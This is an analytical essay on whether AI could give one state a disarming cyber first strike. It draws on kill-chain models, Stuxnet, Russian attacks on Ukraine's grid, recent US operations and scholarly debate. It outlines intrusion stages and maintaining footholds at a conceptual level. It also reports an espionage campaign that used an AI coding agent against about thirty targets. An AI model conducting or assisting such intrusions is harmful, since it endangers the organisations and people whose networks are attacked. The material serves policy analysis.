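# Could AI Give One State Decisive Cyber Superiority?

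## What would count as decisive cyber superiority?

A cyber operation uses computers to act against another party's computers or networks. States mostly run such operations to steal information, and sometimes to corrupt data or stop machines from working. They need skilled people, who are scarce, to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, and then steer the intrusion, often for months.

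Artificial intelligence (AI) already speeds up the search for software flaws, as Lohn noted in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can also drive AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A state whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might run many more operations than its rivals, and against harder targets. Some strategists worry that a large enough lead would let one state shut down another's power grids, communications and military networks in a single surprise attack and leave it unable to fight back.

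Decisive cyber superiority is the ability to disable a rival's important networks at a chosen time while preventing an unacceptable response. A state could use it to launch a disarming cyber first strike, a surprise cyberattack that removes the victim's ability to retaliate. Gaining that superiority and carrying out such a strike both require much more than skill at breaking into computers.

### The steps of an operation

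Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to get into a company that runs a regional electricity grid. It begins with reconnaissance, finding out who works there, which suppliers have remote connections, and what software the company exposes to the internet. It then looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. The most useful kind is a zero-day, for which the defender has no fix because the maker does not yet know of it or has not yet patched it. Next the service writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, and packs it into something that will reach the target, such as a PDF attached to an email.

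When an employee opens the file and the exploit works, the intruders have access, meaning a working foothold inside the network. It will probably be on an office computer, some distance from the machines that control the grid. So they install a program that keeps the foothold open, set up a channel to their own server, collect passwords and move from machine to machine. To stay hidden throughout, they disguise their traffic as ordinary traffic and clean up their traces. Skilled intruders also keep several channels open in case the defenders find one. The last step is the effect, which is what the operation does to the target: copying or corrupting data, or stopping or damaging equipment.

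This outline follows, with small changes, the "kill chain" that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They divided an intrusion into seven phases and argued that the intruder must get through all of them, so a defender can stop the attempt by blocking any one. Their worked example follows one group through three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and thereby discovered a zero-day exploit they had no protection against. In March the intruders reused the exploit with a new means of delivery, and by June the defenders had protections at nearly every phase. At least one protection held each time. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

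That is the experience of a rich company with its own response team. Some attacks need fewer steps. Lohn cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used web software that was enough on its own to let outsiders read other users' private information from a server. A stolen password can also take the place of an exploit.

### Why disruption takes more work than spying

A spy is finished once the data has been stolen, but an attacker who wants to stop the power grid has more to do after breaking in. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes this second stage for attacks on the computers that run physical equipment such as turbines, valves and circuit breakers.

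In this account, the first stage is close to ordinary espionage, in which the attacker gets in and learns how the plant works. In the second stage, the attacker builds a tool for that particular plant and tests it on similar or identically configured systems before delivering it. Testing may require buying the same hardware. Each plant has its own design and safety systems, so an attacker who does not understand the physical process cannot predict what tampering will do. The gap between the two stages can be long.

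Assante and Lee rank a simple denial of service, which makes a system unavailable for a while, as far easier than manipulating the process in a designed way, and easier than an attack that can be repeated. An attacker needs only part of the sequence to spy, but all of it to cause serious and predictable disruption. Havex, a malicious program that is one of their cases, shows how much attackers can learn from the first stage alone. Its operators used it to collect data from thousands of industrial sites around the world over at least three years.

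Spies, who want to remain in a network indefinitely, also treat secrecy differently from saboteurs. A saboteur may want to stay only long enough to cause disruption and may plan from the start to be seen, as Assante observed in a passage reproduced in the SANS Institute's *What Will Your Attack Look Like*. Gaining access takes time, so a state that wants to cause disruption in a war has good reason to gain access in peacetime and keep it for later use, which is called pre-positioning. Lohn reports a suggestion that Russia's cyber forces achieved little at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine because their commanders gave them too little time to prepare.

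Lohn also argues that states can usually turn spying access into destructive access easily. That seems right for an office network, where erasing the disks may be enough, but an attacker targeting a power station must still complete Assante and Lee's second stage. The defender usually cannot tell whether an intruder intends to spy or to destroy, and the intruder may not have decided. Even a spy can cause damage by accident, since just scanning an industrial network for connected machines can make its communication cards fail.

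### Four levels of advantage

People use "cyber superiority" for several quite different positions. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. **Better operations.** A state carries out more cyber operations than others do, and does them better.
2. **Broad access.** It has working footholds in most of a rival's important networks.
3. **Simultaneous disruption.** It can disable those networks together, at a time of its choosing.
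4. **Disruption without reprisal.** It can do this and also prevent retaliation that it would find unacceptable.

Only level 4 is properly called "decisive". At level 3, the victim may have lost its electricity and its banking system but still have its missiles, its allies and its own footholds in the attacker's networks. These make up its retaliatory capability, meaning the cyber, conventional or nuclear forces and the access to enemy networks that a state can still use to respond after an attack.

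Each level requires something that the level below does not provide. A state could run thousands of successful operations against poorly defended targets and still have no access to the most important networks. It could have footholds in all of those networks but, for most of them, no tested tool that would do anything useful when needed. Level 4 also depends on who the rival is, because it includes the word "unacceptable". A government might accept weeks of retaliatory hacking for a large enough gain, but it is very unlikely to accept a nuclear strike on one of its cities. Level 4 is therefore much harder to reach against a nuclear-armed state than against one without nuclear weapons.

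Many public claims about cyber power are evidence for level 1 or level 2 only. If an AI company announces that its model has found flaws that human experts missed, it is describing its own product's ability at the early steps of an operation. If a government announces that foreign intruders are inside its water and power companies, it is reporting access, perhaps to a few networks out of many. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the US government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. That would be an enormous advantage at level 1, but how much of it would carry over to level 3 depends on things a programmer does not control, such as whether anyone can obtain the right turbine controller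 to test on.

### Attacking forces and attacking society

Nuclear strategists faced a version of this problem in the 1950s. They distinguished counterforce attacks, on the enemy's military forces and above all its nuclear weapons, from countervalue attacks, on its cities and economy. In a 1954 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Nathan Twining, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said the United States could now aim "to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him". The rival doctrine, mutual assured destruction, required a much less capable force. *In the Shadow of MAD*, from the same magazine, explains that it needed only enough warheads to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's population centers and industry. A counterforce strike against an opponent with that ability has to be almost perfect.

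Princeton University (2024) described cyber operations as a non-nuclear means of disrupting both critical infrastructure and the command, control and communications facilities that a military depends on. An attack on infrastructure alone is an attack on society, and even if complete, it leaves the victim with a strong motive to retaliate and most of the means to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) imagines an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a state's critical infrastructure, and classes it among weapons that confer sweeping advantages "without nullifying an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Such a weapon would reach level 3 but not level 4.

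A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model, gives an idea of how much the last level matters. For a nuclear standoff it works out the smallest prize, V*, that would make a first strike worthwhile:

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage that the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. If, for illustration, D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of disarming the victim is worthwhile only for a prize of at least 102. The required prize falls to about 12 at a 90 percent chance and about 2 at 99 percent. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the attacker's doubt about whether the strike will work.

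The same work then argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, is different because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and face no credible second strike. Level 4 is an assumption in that model, and the formula gives no reason to think that AI would produce it.

### The offense-defense balance

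The offense-defense balance, which is easy to mistake for superiority, is the relative cost and difficulty of attacking and defending successfully. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight, since each has more reason to strike where attacking is easier. An old rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Lohn found no consensus on which side has the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe the attacker does, and he collected nine arguments for each side. He also found that people used the phrase for different things (money spent, damage done, the leverage that a weak state gains over a strong one) and doubted that a single definition was feasible. Under any definition, a balance that favors attack favors it for everyone with the necessary skill, including the victim. If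 every competent state could wreck every other's networks, none of them would have decisive superiority.

### The idea before AI

The hope of winning wars through information predates AI, which has now revived it. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, written at the US research organization RAND, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) predicted wars in which neither mass nor mobility would decide the outcome. Instead, the side that knew more and could keep its opponent uninformed would "enjoy decisive advantages". They were writing about armed forces, with examples from the Mongols to the Blitzkrieg, and they had in mind a commander who could see the battlefield while the enemy could not.

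Two years later, concern had shifted from the battlefield to the home country. Between January and June 1995, RAND ran an exercise six times with senior US officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries, using a method it had developed for nuclear crises. In the scenario, set around the year 2000, Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and also attacked information systems. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson 1996) reported that participants soon stopped thinking about a single region, because targets in the United States were as exposed as those near the fighting. The report listed low entry cost first among the features of this kind of war, since an attacker might need only expertise and access to important networks, without much money or a state's backing. A capability open to so many attackers is nearly the opposite of a superiority that one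 leading power could hold. Molander and colleagues found no agreement on how serious the threat was.

Warnings of an "electronic" and later a "cyber" Pearl Harbor brought the same fear to the public. Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known warning in October 2012, describing an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Pearl Harbor is a reasonable comparison for surprise but not for decisive superiority, because the United States won the war even though the Japanese attack of 1941 sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbor.

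The explicit claim that a cyberattack might leave the victim unable to retaliate is more recent. American Cold War strategists used the phrase "splendid first strike" for a nuclear attack so successful that the enemy could barely retaliate, if at all. In March 2025, Mitre adapted the phrase to "splendid first cyber strike", drawing on a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. He said AGI "might" make such a strike possible by being exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In his written testimony, the strike "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", but the shorter spoken version he recorded for RAND omits those words. Even the written version mentions only cyber retaliation, and a state that could no longer hack back might still have aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons.

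## What did earlier advantages in cyber power achieve?

Several states have held a large lead in cyber operations over a particular opponent, and some have used it. Most of these operations predate capable AI agents, so they show what skilled people could do with enough time and money.

### The reach of the NSA

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, gave journalists thousands of its secret documents. They described how the agency and its partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand collected data from undersea cables and listened to foreign leaders' phone calls. The documents most relevant to cyber superiority are the budget papers that Gellman and Nakashima described in the *Washington Post* that August. According to these papers, US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive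 cyber operations in 2011. That year an NSA program called GENIE had implants, hidden software that maintains access, in 68,975 machines around the world. Its staff of 1,870 made full use of only 8,448 of those machines, or about 12 percent.

The United States, then the leading cyber power, therefore had far more access than people to exploit it, and the NSA was already building an automated system to manage the millions of implants it hoped to have. In another leaked document, a directive of October 2012, the president told officials to list foreign targets that the United States might attack through their networks. He also warned that preparing an attack could take considerable time and effort if the access and tools for a target did not yet exist.

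This was an enormous lead at level 1 (better operations) and covered much of level 2 (broad access). It yielded intelligence, most of which outsiders cannot value. It did not let Washington control what its rivals did. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in February 2013. When Russia seized Crimea a year later, US officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had intercepted no communications in which Russian leaders discussed the plan.

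### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of state cyber sabotage. Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has confirmed this.

The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Its control network had no internet connection, so Stuxnet spread on USB drives and exploited four zero-days in Windows. When it found the right equipment, it waited, then raised the frequency driving the motors from 1,064 hertz to 1,410 for about 15 minutes. Roughly a month later, it cut the frequency to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. Throughout, it showed the plant's operators recorded readings from normal running. Its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type, the kind of rehearsal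 Assante and Lee include in their second stage.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged it plausible that Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges then installed there. They relied on counts by international inspectors, who had seen Iran remove machines around the turn of 2010 but had not learned why. This model of centrifuge often broke down, so sabotage may not explain every loss. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

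The delay is more disputed. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argues that the inspectors' figures do not show such a delay, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its enrichment capacity grew over the same period. Barzashka's case seems stronger on the public figures, though the officials may have been comparing the result with a faster expansion that Iran had planned. Iran did not give up enrichment. It accepted limits in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiation, and the United States bombed Natanz in 2025.

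### Glowing Symphony

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, was a far weaker opponent. In November 2016 US Cyber Command, which conducts the US military's cyber operations, attacked the group's media operation. Temple-Raston (2019), who interviewed participants for the US broadcaster NPR, reported that most of the group's magazines and videos passed through about ten accounts and servers. The operators got in with deceptive emails, and later deleted files and changed passwords to lock the administrators out. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that the United States first acknowledged using offensive cyber capabilities in 2016, in connection with this campaign.

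Accounts of the result differ. The commanders told Temple-Raston that the media operation had been greatly weakened within six months. The *Washington Post* reported that the group had often restored its material or moved it to other servers. Ash Carter, who had pressed for the campaign as secretary of defense, wrote in 2017 that Cyber Command's work against the Islamic State had largely disappointed him. Carter and the commanders all had reputations at stake, but self-interest explains his judgment less easily than theirs. The Islamic State lost Mosul and Raqqa in 2017 to ground troops with air support, and its followers went on publishing.

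### Russia against Georgia and Ukraine

When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, hackers defaced about fifty government, news and financial websites or overwhelmed them with traffic. Nobody has publicly proved that the Russian state directed them. Georgia's central bank told banks to suspend electronic services for about ten days, and the government moved some of its pages to hosts abroad. For several days Georgian ministers had trouble presenting their side of the story to the world. Russian ground forces won the war in five days, and the website attacks had no clear effect on any battle.

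On December 23, 2015, intruders took remote control of the operators' screens at three regional power distributors in Ukraine and opened the circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the networks for at least six months. They also wiped computers and jammed a call center with fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to every customer within about six hours. A year later, the same group switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv that carried about a fifth of the capital's load. That outage lasted a little over an hour. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with both attacks.

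Slowik (2019), an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued that the attackers in 2016 had also hoped that engineers might wreck their own machinery when they restored the power. The attackers' software tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, but failed because it contained mistakes. If he is right, the difficulty of the attack limited the damage as much as the Russians' intentions did. NotPetya, which Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, did far more economic damage, but its makers lost control of it and it spread around the world. None of these attacks forced Ukraine into concessions. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov 2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks by both sides with the fighting in eastern Ukraine and found no discernible effect on the battlefield.

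Russia chose the date of its February 2022 invasion and had years of experience in Ukrainian networks, but it failed to take Kyiv. About an hour before its troops crossed the border, its hackers sent destructive commands to the modems of a satellite internet service that belonged to the American company Viasat and that Ukraine's army and police used. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the next month. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications, but several months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup.

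Within weeks, the Russian attackers had used up their initial technical resources and turned to simpler, more opportunistic methods, according to an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment cited in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington research center CNAS, calls the role of cyberattacks "relatively modest" and attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of human labor that a sophisticated attack takes. Later in 2022, RUSI recounts, a Russian military hacking unit did combine a power cut with missile strikes, and then wiped computers to add to the damage. By then, missiles were the larger threat to the grid.

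### Venezuela, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces flew into Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro in Operation Absolute Resolve. Parts of the city lost power, and many reports attributed the outage to a precision cyberattack.

Officials have said less than that on the record. President Trump said the lights were largely off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had begun "layering different effects" to create a pathway for the force. General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, told the Senate in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that his people had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront of Everything’* that when senators asked for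 specifics in January, the witnesses declined to give any in an open hearing.

Unnamed officials made more detailed claims, telling the *New York Times* that a cyber operation had cut power to most of Caracas for a few minutes and interfered with military radar. Some neighborhoods near the base where the Americans seized Maduro went without power for three days, according to *Why I’m withholding certainty that “precise” US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, a skeptical reading of that report.

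There is also visible evidence of a physical cause. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations. The grid and military experts it interviewed agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. A Venezuelan systems engineer told CyberScoop that her team saw no widespread blackout, and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, longer than one would expect from a purely digital attack. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes the state power company, which mentioned only a "planned maneuver" against substations around the capital.

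The Americans may have used both methods, with a cyberattack to blind the defenders for a few minutes and gunfire to keep the power off. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, made a similar suggestion to CyberScoop. He also described the grid as old, poorly defended and "an easy cyber target", and thought it had probably taken months to find the cyber targets but only days to work out the physical ones. The raid achieved its purpose, but it also involved about 150 aircraft, some built to jam radar. RUSI argues that even if a cyberattack did turn off the lights, success depended on disabling the air defenses, which jamming or bombs could have done. Maduro's vice president stayed on to run the government.

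### Iran, 2025 and 2026

A harder test came in June 2025, when American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Caine publicly credited Cyber Command with supporting the strikes. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) gives details from unnamed officials. They said the operators avoided the fortified sites' own systems, which would have been difficult to enter, and attacked a single device on a connected military network. They said this helped keep Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at the bombers.

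The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attack began a much larger campaign, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Two days later Caine gave the fullest official account so far of a US cyber operation in wartime. According to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, he called Cyber Command and Space Command "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors, and that Iran could no longer "see, coordinate or respond effectively".

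*The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarizes further details from the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's sources said that Israel was watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, had penetrated the mobile phone networks, and used both to confirm that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. An operation against the phone system near his compound then kept warnings from reaching his guards. Israel had spent years building this access. The newspaper's sources conceded that the feeds became less useful once bombs were falling, because people stopped following their routines.

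About four hours into the attack, the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. It does this whenever it fears unrest, so Uren doubts that foreign hacking was the only reason. But he argues more generally that the better a cyber campaign goes, the more reason the victim has to disconnect, so the attacker's dominance may be useful for only a few hours.

Taken literally, Caine's statement describes something close to level 4, where the victim cannot respond. Events in the following months do not support that description. Anews' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that American airmen in the region faced 1,200 alarms for incoming fire, and that Iranian missiles and drones badly depleted interceptor stocks. By September the war had killed 18 US service members and wounded 824. US forces had also hit more than 13,000 military targets in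 38 days of combat missions, so the opening cyber operations did not remove the need for a long bombing campaign, whatever they did to Iran's networks. Caine may have been right about the first hours, but nobody outside the US government can check.

Iran also kept its ability to hack back. A group linked to the Iranian government claimed to have disrupted Stryker, an American maker of medical devices (Williams, 2026, *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*). Eight months after the first strikes, US officials suspected Iran of attacking freezers on military bases and equipment at water-treatment plants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials suspect Iran of cyberattacks on military base freezers*). These incidents were minor compared with the missiles. In a Small Wars Journal (2026) debate, assessments of the political result range from a failure of US and Israeli strategy, because the Iranian state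 survived, to a limited success that constrains Iran's ability to project power.

### How scholars have read the record

The political scientist Erik Gartzke set out the main skeptical argument in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), before most of this had happened. He complained that people kept listing what an attacker could do through a network without asking how it would help the attacker win anything. States fight to take or keep something, or to make an opponent give way. Damage done through a network is usually temporary, because the victim repairs it. The damage therefore matters if the attacker uses the time before the repair to do something lasting, such as destroying forces or occupying territory, which only an already strong state can do.

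Gartzke also argued that cyber threats are poorly suited to coercion. A state can parade its missiles without weakening them, but if it reveals how it would enter a rival's network, the rival fixes the vulnerability. He concluded that cyber operations would mostly accompany conventional force and add to the leading powers' advantages.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay used a single case to test a similar view, made up of three common beliefs: that the internet favors weak states over strong ones, that attack is getting easier and defense harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. He found the reverse of each in Stuxnet. Only a rich state with excellent intelligence could have built it. Turning access into a weapon was complicated and uncertain, which gave the defender more opportunity than people assumed. The attackers chose a deniable, limited method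 because they feared the consequences of an open strike, so deterrence was working on them.

Lindsay's first finding, that cyber operations favor the strong, partly supports the idea of AI-enabled superiority, because a state that became much stronger ought to gain from them. But he thought the gain was marginal, and Stuxnet targeted only one plant.

Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, asked why Russia had made so little use of cyberattacks. Most experts had expected such attacks to support the invasion or replace some of the fighting. Kostyuk and Gartzke argued that states seldom use them in either way, because hackers deal in information while armies take ground, so the two mostly work separately. They therefore considered what happened in Ukraine normal. The Viasat attack was already an exception to this pattern, and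 the American operations of 2025 and 2026 are larger ones. Cyber Command's acting chief told senators that it now treats a cyber capability "just like we would a kinetic capability", The Record reported. These operations fit the 2022 argument less well than Gartzke's 2013 argument that cyber tools accompany force.

Later assessments mostly agree with Gartzke. The Atlantic Council found that cyberattacks gave "no decisive edge" to either side in the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* calls the usual advantage from cyber operations incremental. Sulmeyer (2026) expects AI to change matters, but accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects.

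### Could the record mislead?

Those who think AI could give one state decisive cyber superiority have several replies. One is that the public sees only a small part of cyber operations. Cyber Command's director said it carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026), and outsiders could describe only a handful of them. These missions need not have been attacks, because the command also hunts for intruders in allied networks. Still, good sabotage can pass for an accident. Stuxnet had been damaging centrifuges for months before anyone outside the operation identified it, and without that discovery the public would not know about the attack.

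Governments hide failures as well as successes. A government can conceal that it has read a rival's mail or damaged some of its machinery, but it could hardly conceal that it had shut down most of another country's important networks and left that country unable to respond. The public record therefore probably understates success at levels 1 and 2, but a success at level 4 is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

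The skeptics may also be using the wrong measure when they look at how long blackouts last. A few minutes without radar are enough if bombers arrive in those minutes. An attacker who wanted to disarm a rival would presumably use missiles and aircraft as well, and would need the rival's networks down only until those had struck. The 2025 strikes on Iran are the best evidence for this, if the unnamed officials described them correctly, but Iran's defenses were much weaker than a great power's. Erica Lonergan, who worked on US cyber strategy for a congressional commission, told The Record that Iran and Venezuela were close to ideal cases for using cyber operations to support conventional forces. She would not generalize from them to a conflict with an adversary like China.

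The most serious objection is that no state has yet tried an all-out cyberattack on a peer. Stuxnet's makers wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program without starting a war. Russia switched off Ukrainian substations while it still denied taking part in the fighting. Operations with limited aims are weak evidence of what a state would do if it held nothing back. The footholds in American infrastructure that US officials attribute to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, suggest that at least one government is preparing for a larger operation.

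The United States once planned an attack nearer to that scale. Sanger and Mazzetti reported in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the operation, called Nitro Zeus, was meant to disable Iran's air defenses, its communications and important parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. At its height the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars, although the targets were only parts of the networks of one middle-sized country without nuclear weapons. The 2015 agreement made the operation unnecessary, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

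## How could an AI lead produce a disarming cyber strike?

Disarming a great power would involve many more targets than Nitro Zeus had, and preparing the attack without AI would take more experts than any state employs. If AI agents could do most of the experts' work, the state with the best agents could prepare an attack of that size despite the shortage.

### The shortage of experts

In a July 2026 paper, Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the US Department of Defense, gives three reasons why states have mostly used cyber operations as tactical tools. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations. Complicated secrecy rules could keep the officers planning a campaign from learning that a useful tool existed. And attackers could not assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to change all three, but mainly to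 relieve the shortage of experts, which he thinks has limited strategic results the most.

Extra AI agents would let a state attack more targets, but if it still could not predict the effects, it would not know whether the victim would be able to respond. The agents would make a disarming first strike much more attractive only if they also made its effects more predictable.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) make a bolder case in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, tracing nearly every weakness of cyber operations to the limits of human operators. They discuss what the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer called the subversive trilemma: an operation can be fast, intense or well controlled, but gaining more of one usually means losing some of the other two. A team that hurries has less time to study its target, so it may do little damage or damage the wrong things. Bahrami and colleagues think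 this trade-off exists because the work is too complex for people to do everything at once, so a machine that adapts to each target could offer more speed, intensity and control at once. They leave open whether AI would eliminate the trade-off or only reduce it. Both lead authors work for companies with an interest in the subject. Dreadnode builds AI agents for offensive security, and Cisco sells network security.

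### The chain from flaws to a strike

Bahrami and colleagues describe most of the steps by which an AI lead could turn into a disarming strike. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, supplies the last. The attacker would use AI to:

1. find vulnerabilities in bulk in the software and equipment that the rival uses;
2. turn them into working exploits before the rival installs fixes;
3. gain access to a large number of important networks in parallel, and keep it;
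4. learn each network well enough to know how to disable it;
5. trigger the effects together;
6. repair the attacker's own networks beforehand, so that the rival cannot answer in kind.

A disarming strike requires all six to work. A state that excelled at finding flaws but could not predict what its attacks would do to a power station would be very good at espionage, but it could not rely on those attacks to disarm an opponent.

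### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AI has made its most visible progress at the start of the chain. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits. This is the company's account of its own product. Coalfire's *Collapse of Enterprise Security Timelines* (2026) repeats it, but Coalfire sells security services.

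Bahrami and colleagues argue that Gartzke's objection to cyber threats, that revealing an exploit wastes it, holds only while exploits are scarce. If an AI system keeps producing new ones, its owner can lose one, or deliberately reveal one, and still reach the same target another way, so the threat remains even after the rival repairs that flaw.

Speed also matters, because an exploit keeps working until the target's owner installs the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organizations that put off patching, sometimes because they think attackers would gain little from targeting them. AI weakens that reasoning because each additional attack takes fewer resources. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, so organizations that patch slowly stay exposed for longer.

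Small manufacturers and similar organizations would probably be easier to breach than the missile forces that a disarming strike must disable. A government that relies on those forces for survival presumably protects their networks more carefully. But the forces may buy parts from these manufacturers, which could give an attacker a way in.

### Getting in and staying in

In 2011, the NSA had too few people to make full use of most of its implants. AI agents could remove that limit if they could run intrusions without a human operator for each one. Just Security uses the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for systems that would conduct whole campaigns on their own, at the level of the most sophisticated state hackers. The closest example so far is a 2025 espionage operation in which a group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic believes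 the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The attacker must also keep its access until the strike. A foothold can stop working when the owner replaces a machine, changes a setting or updates software, and the intruder may not find out until the day of the attack. No human team could check thousands of footholds every day. Bahrami and colleagues propose an AI system that watches every target continuously, adjusts to changes and maintains several ways in.

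Having several independent routes into each target would help an attacker keep access to more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 50 percent chance of still working when the attacker needs it. With one route into each of 1,000 targets, the attacker should expect to lose access to 500. With five independent routes into each, the chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so the attacker should expect to lose access to about 31 targets. With ten routes into each, the expected loss is about one target.

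If AI could supply those routes easily, cyberweapons would become much more dependable. But the calculation works only if the routes fail independently, and often they would not. One software update might close all ten. Defenders who find one intruder will look for others, and they might warn every other organization that uses the same equipment.

### Learning the targets and striking together

Agents also have to work out how to disable the systems they have entered. A Congressional Research Service report, summarized by Legis1, found that AI agents let attackers do work that normally takes teams of sophisticated hackers, including analyzing target systems and examining large amounts of stolen data. An agent that had copied a power company's manuals, wiring diagrams and maintenance records might be able to plan a way of shutting it down. Thousands of agents could do the same at other companies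 at the same time. The attacker would still have to go through Assante and Lee's testing stage, which may require the physical equipment.

Bahrami and colleagues regard Israel as the state that has come closest to holding such attacks ready for use. They attribute to Israel the attacks that disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 gas stations in October 2021 and about 70 percent in December 2023, even though Iran had had two years to improve its defenses. In June 2022, attackers made a steel mill spill molten metal and start a fire, reportedly after checking the security cameras to make sure no one was on the floor. They hit two other steel companies at the same time.

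These cases suggest that a capable state can reach civilian systems repeatedly and time its attacks for political reasons. They are weaker evidence about AI. The first gas station attack came before capable AI agents existed, and Bahrami and colleagues assert but do not show that nobody could maintain access to so many Iranian sectors by human effort alone. The attackers also targeted the stations' payment systems, so they did not have to learn how thousands of different machines worked.

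Disabling many networks together should do more harm than disabling them one after another, because repair crews cannot be everywhere. Bahrami and colleagues compare the velocity of attack, Vₐ, with the velocity of recovery, Vᵣ. In the simplest version, if the attacker causes Vₐ new faults a day and the victim repairs Vᵣ, then after t days the backlog B is:

$$B = (V_a - V_r)\,t$$

At 20 new faults and 5 repairs a day, for example, the victim would have 210 faults outstanding after two weeks.

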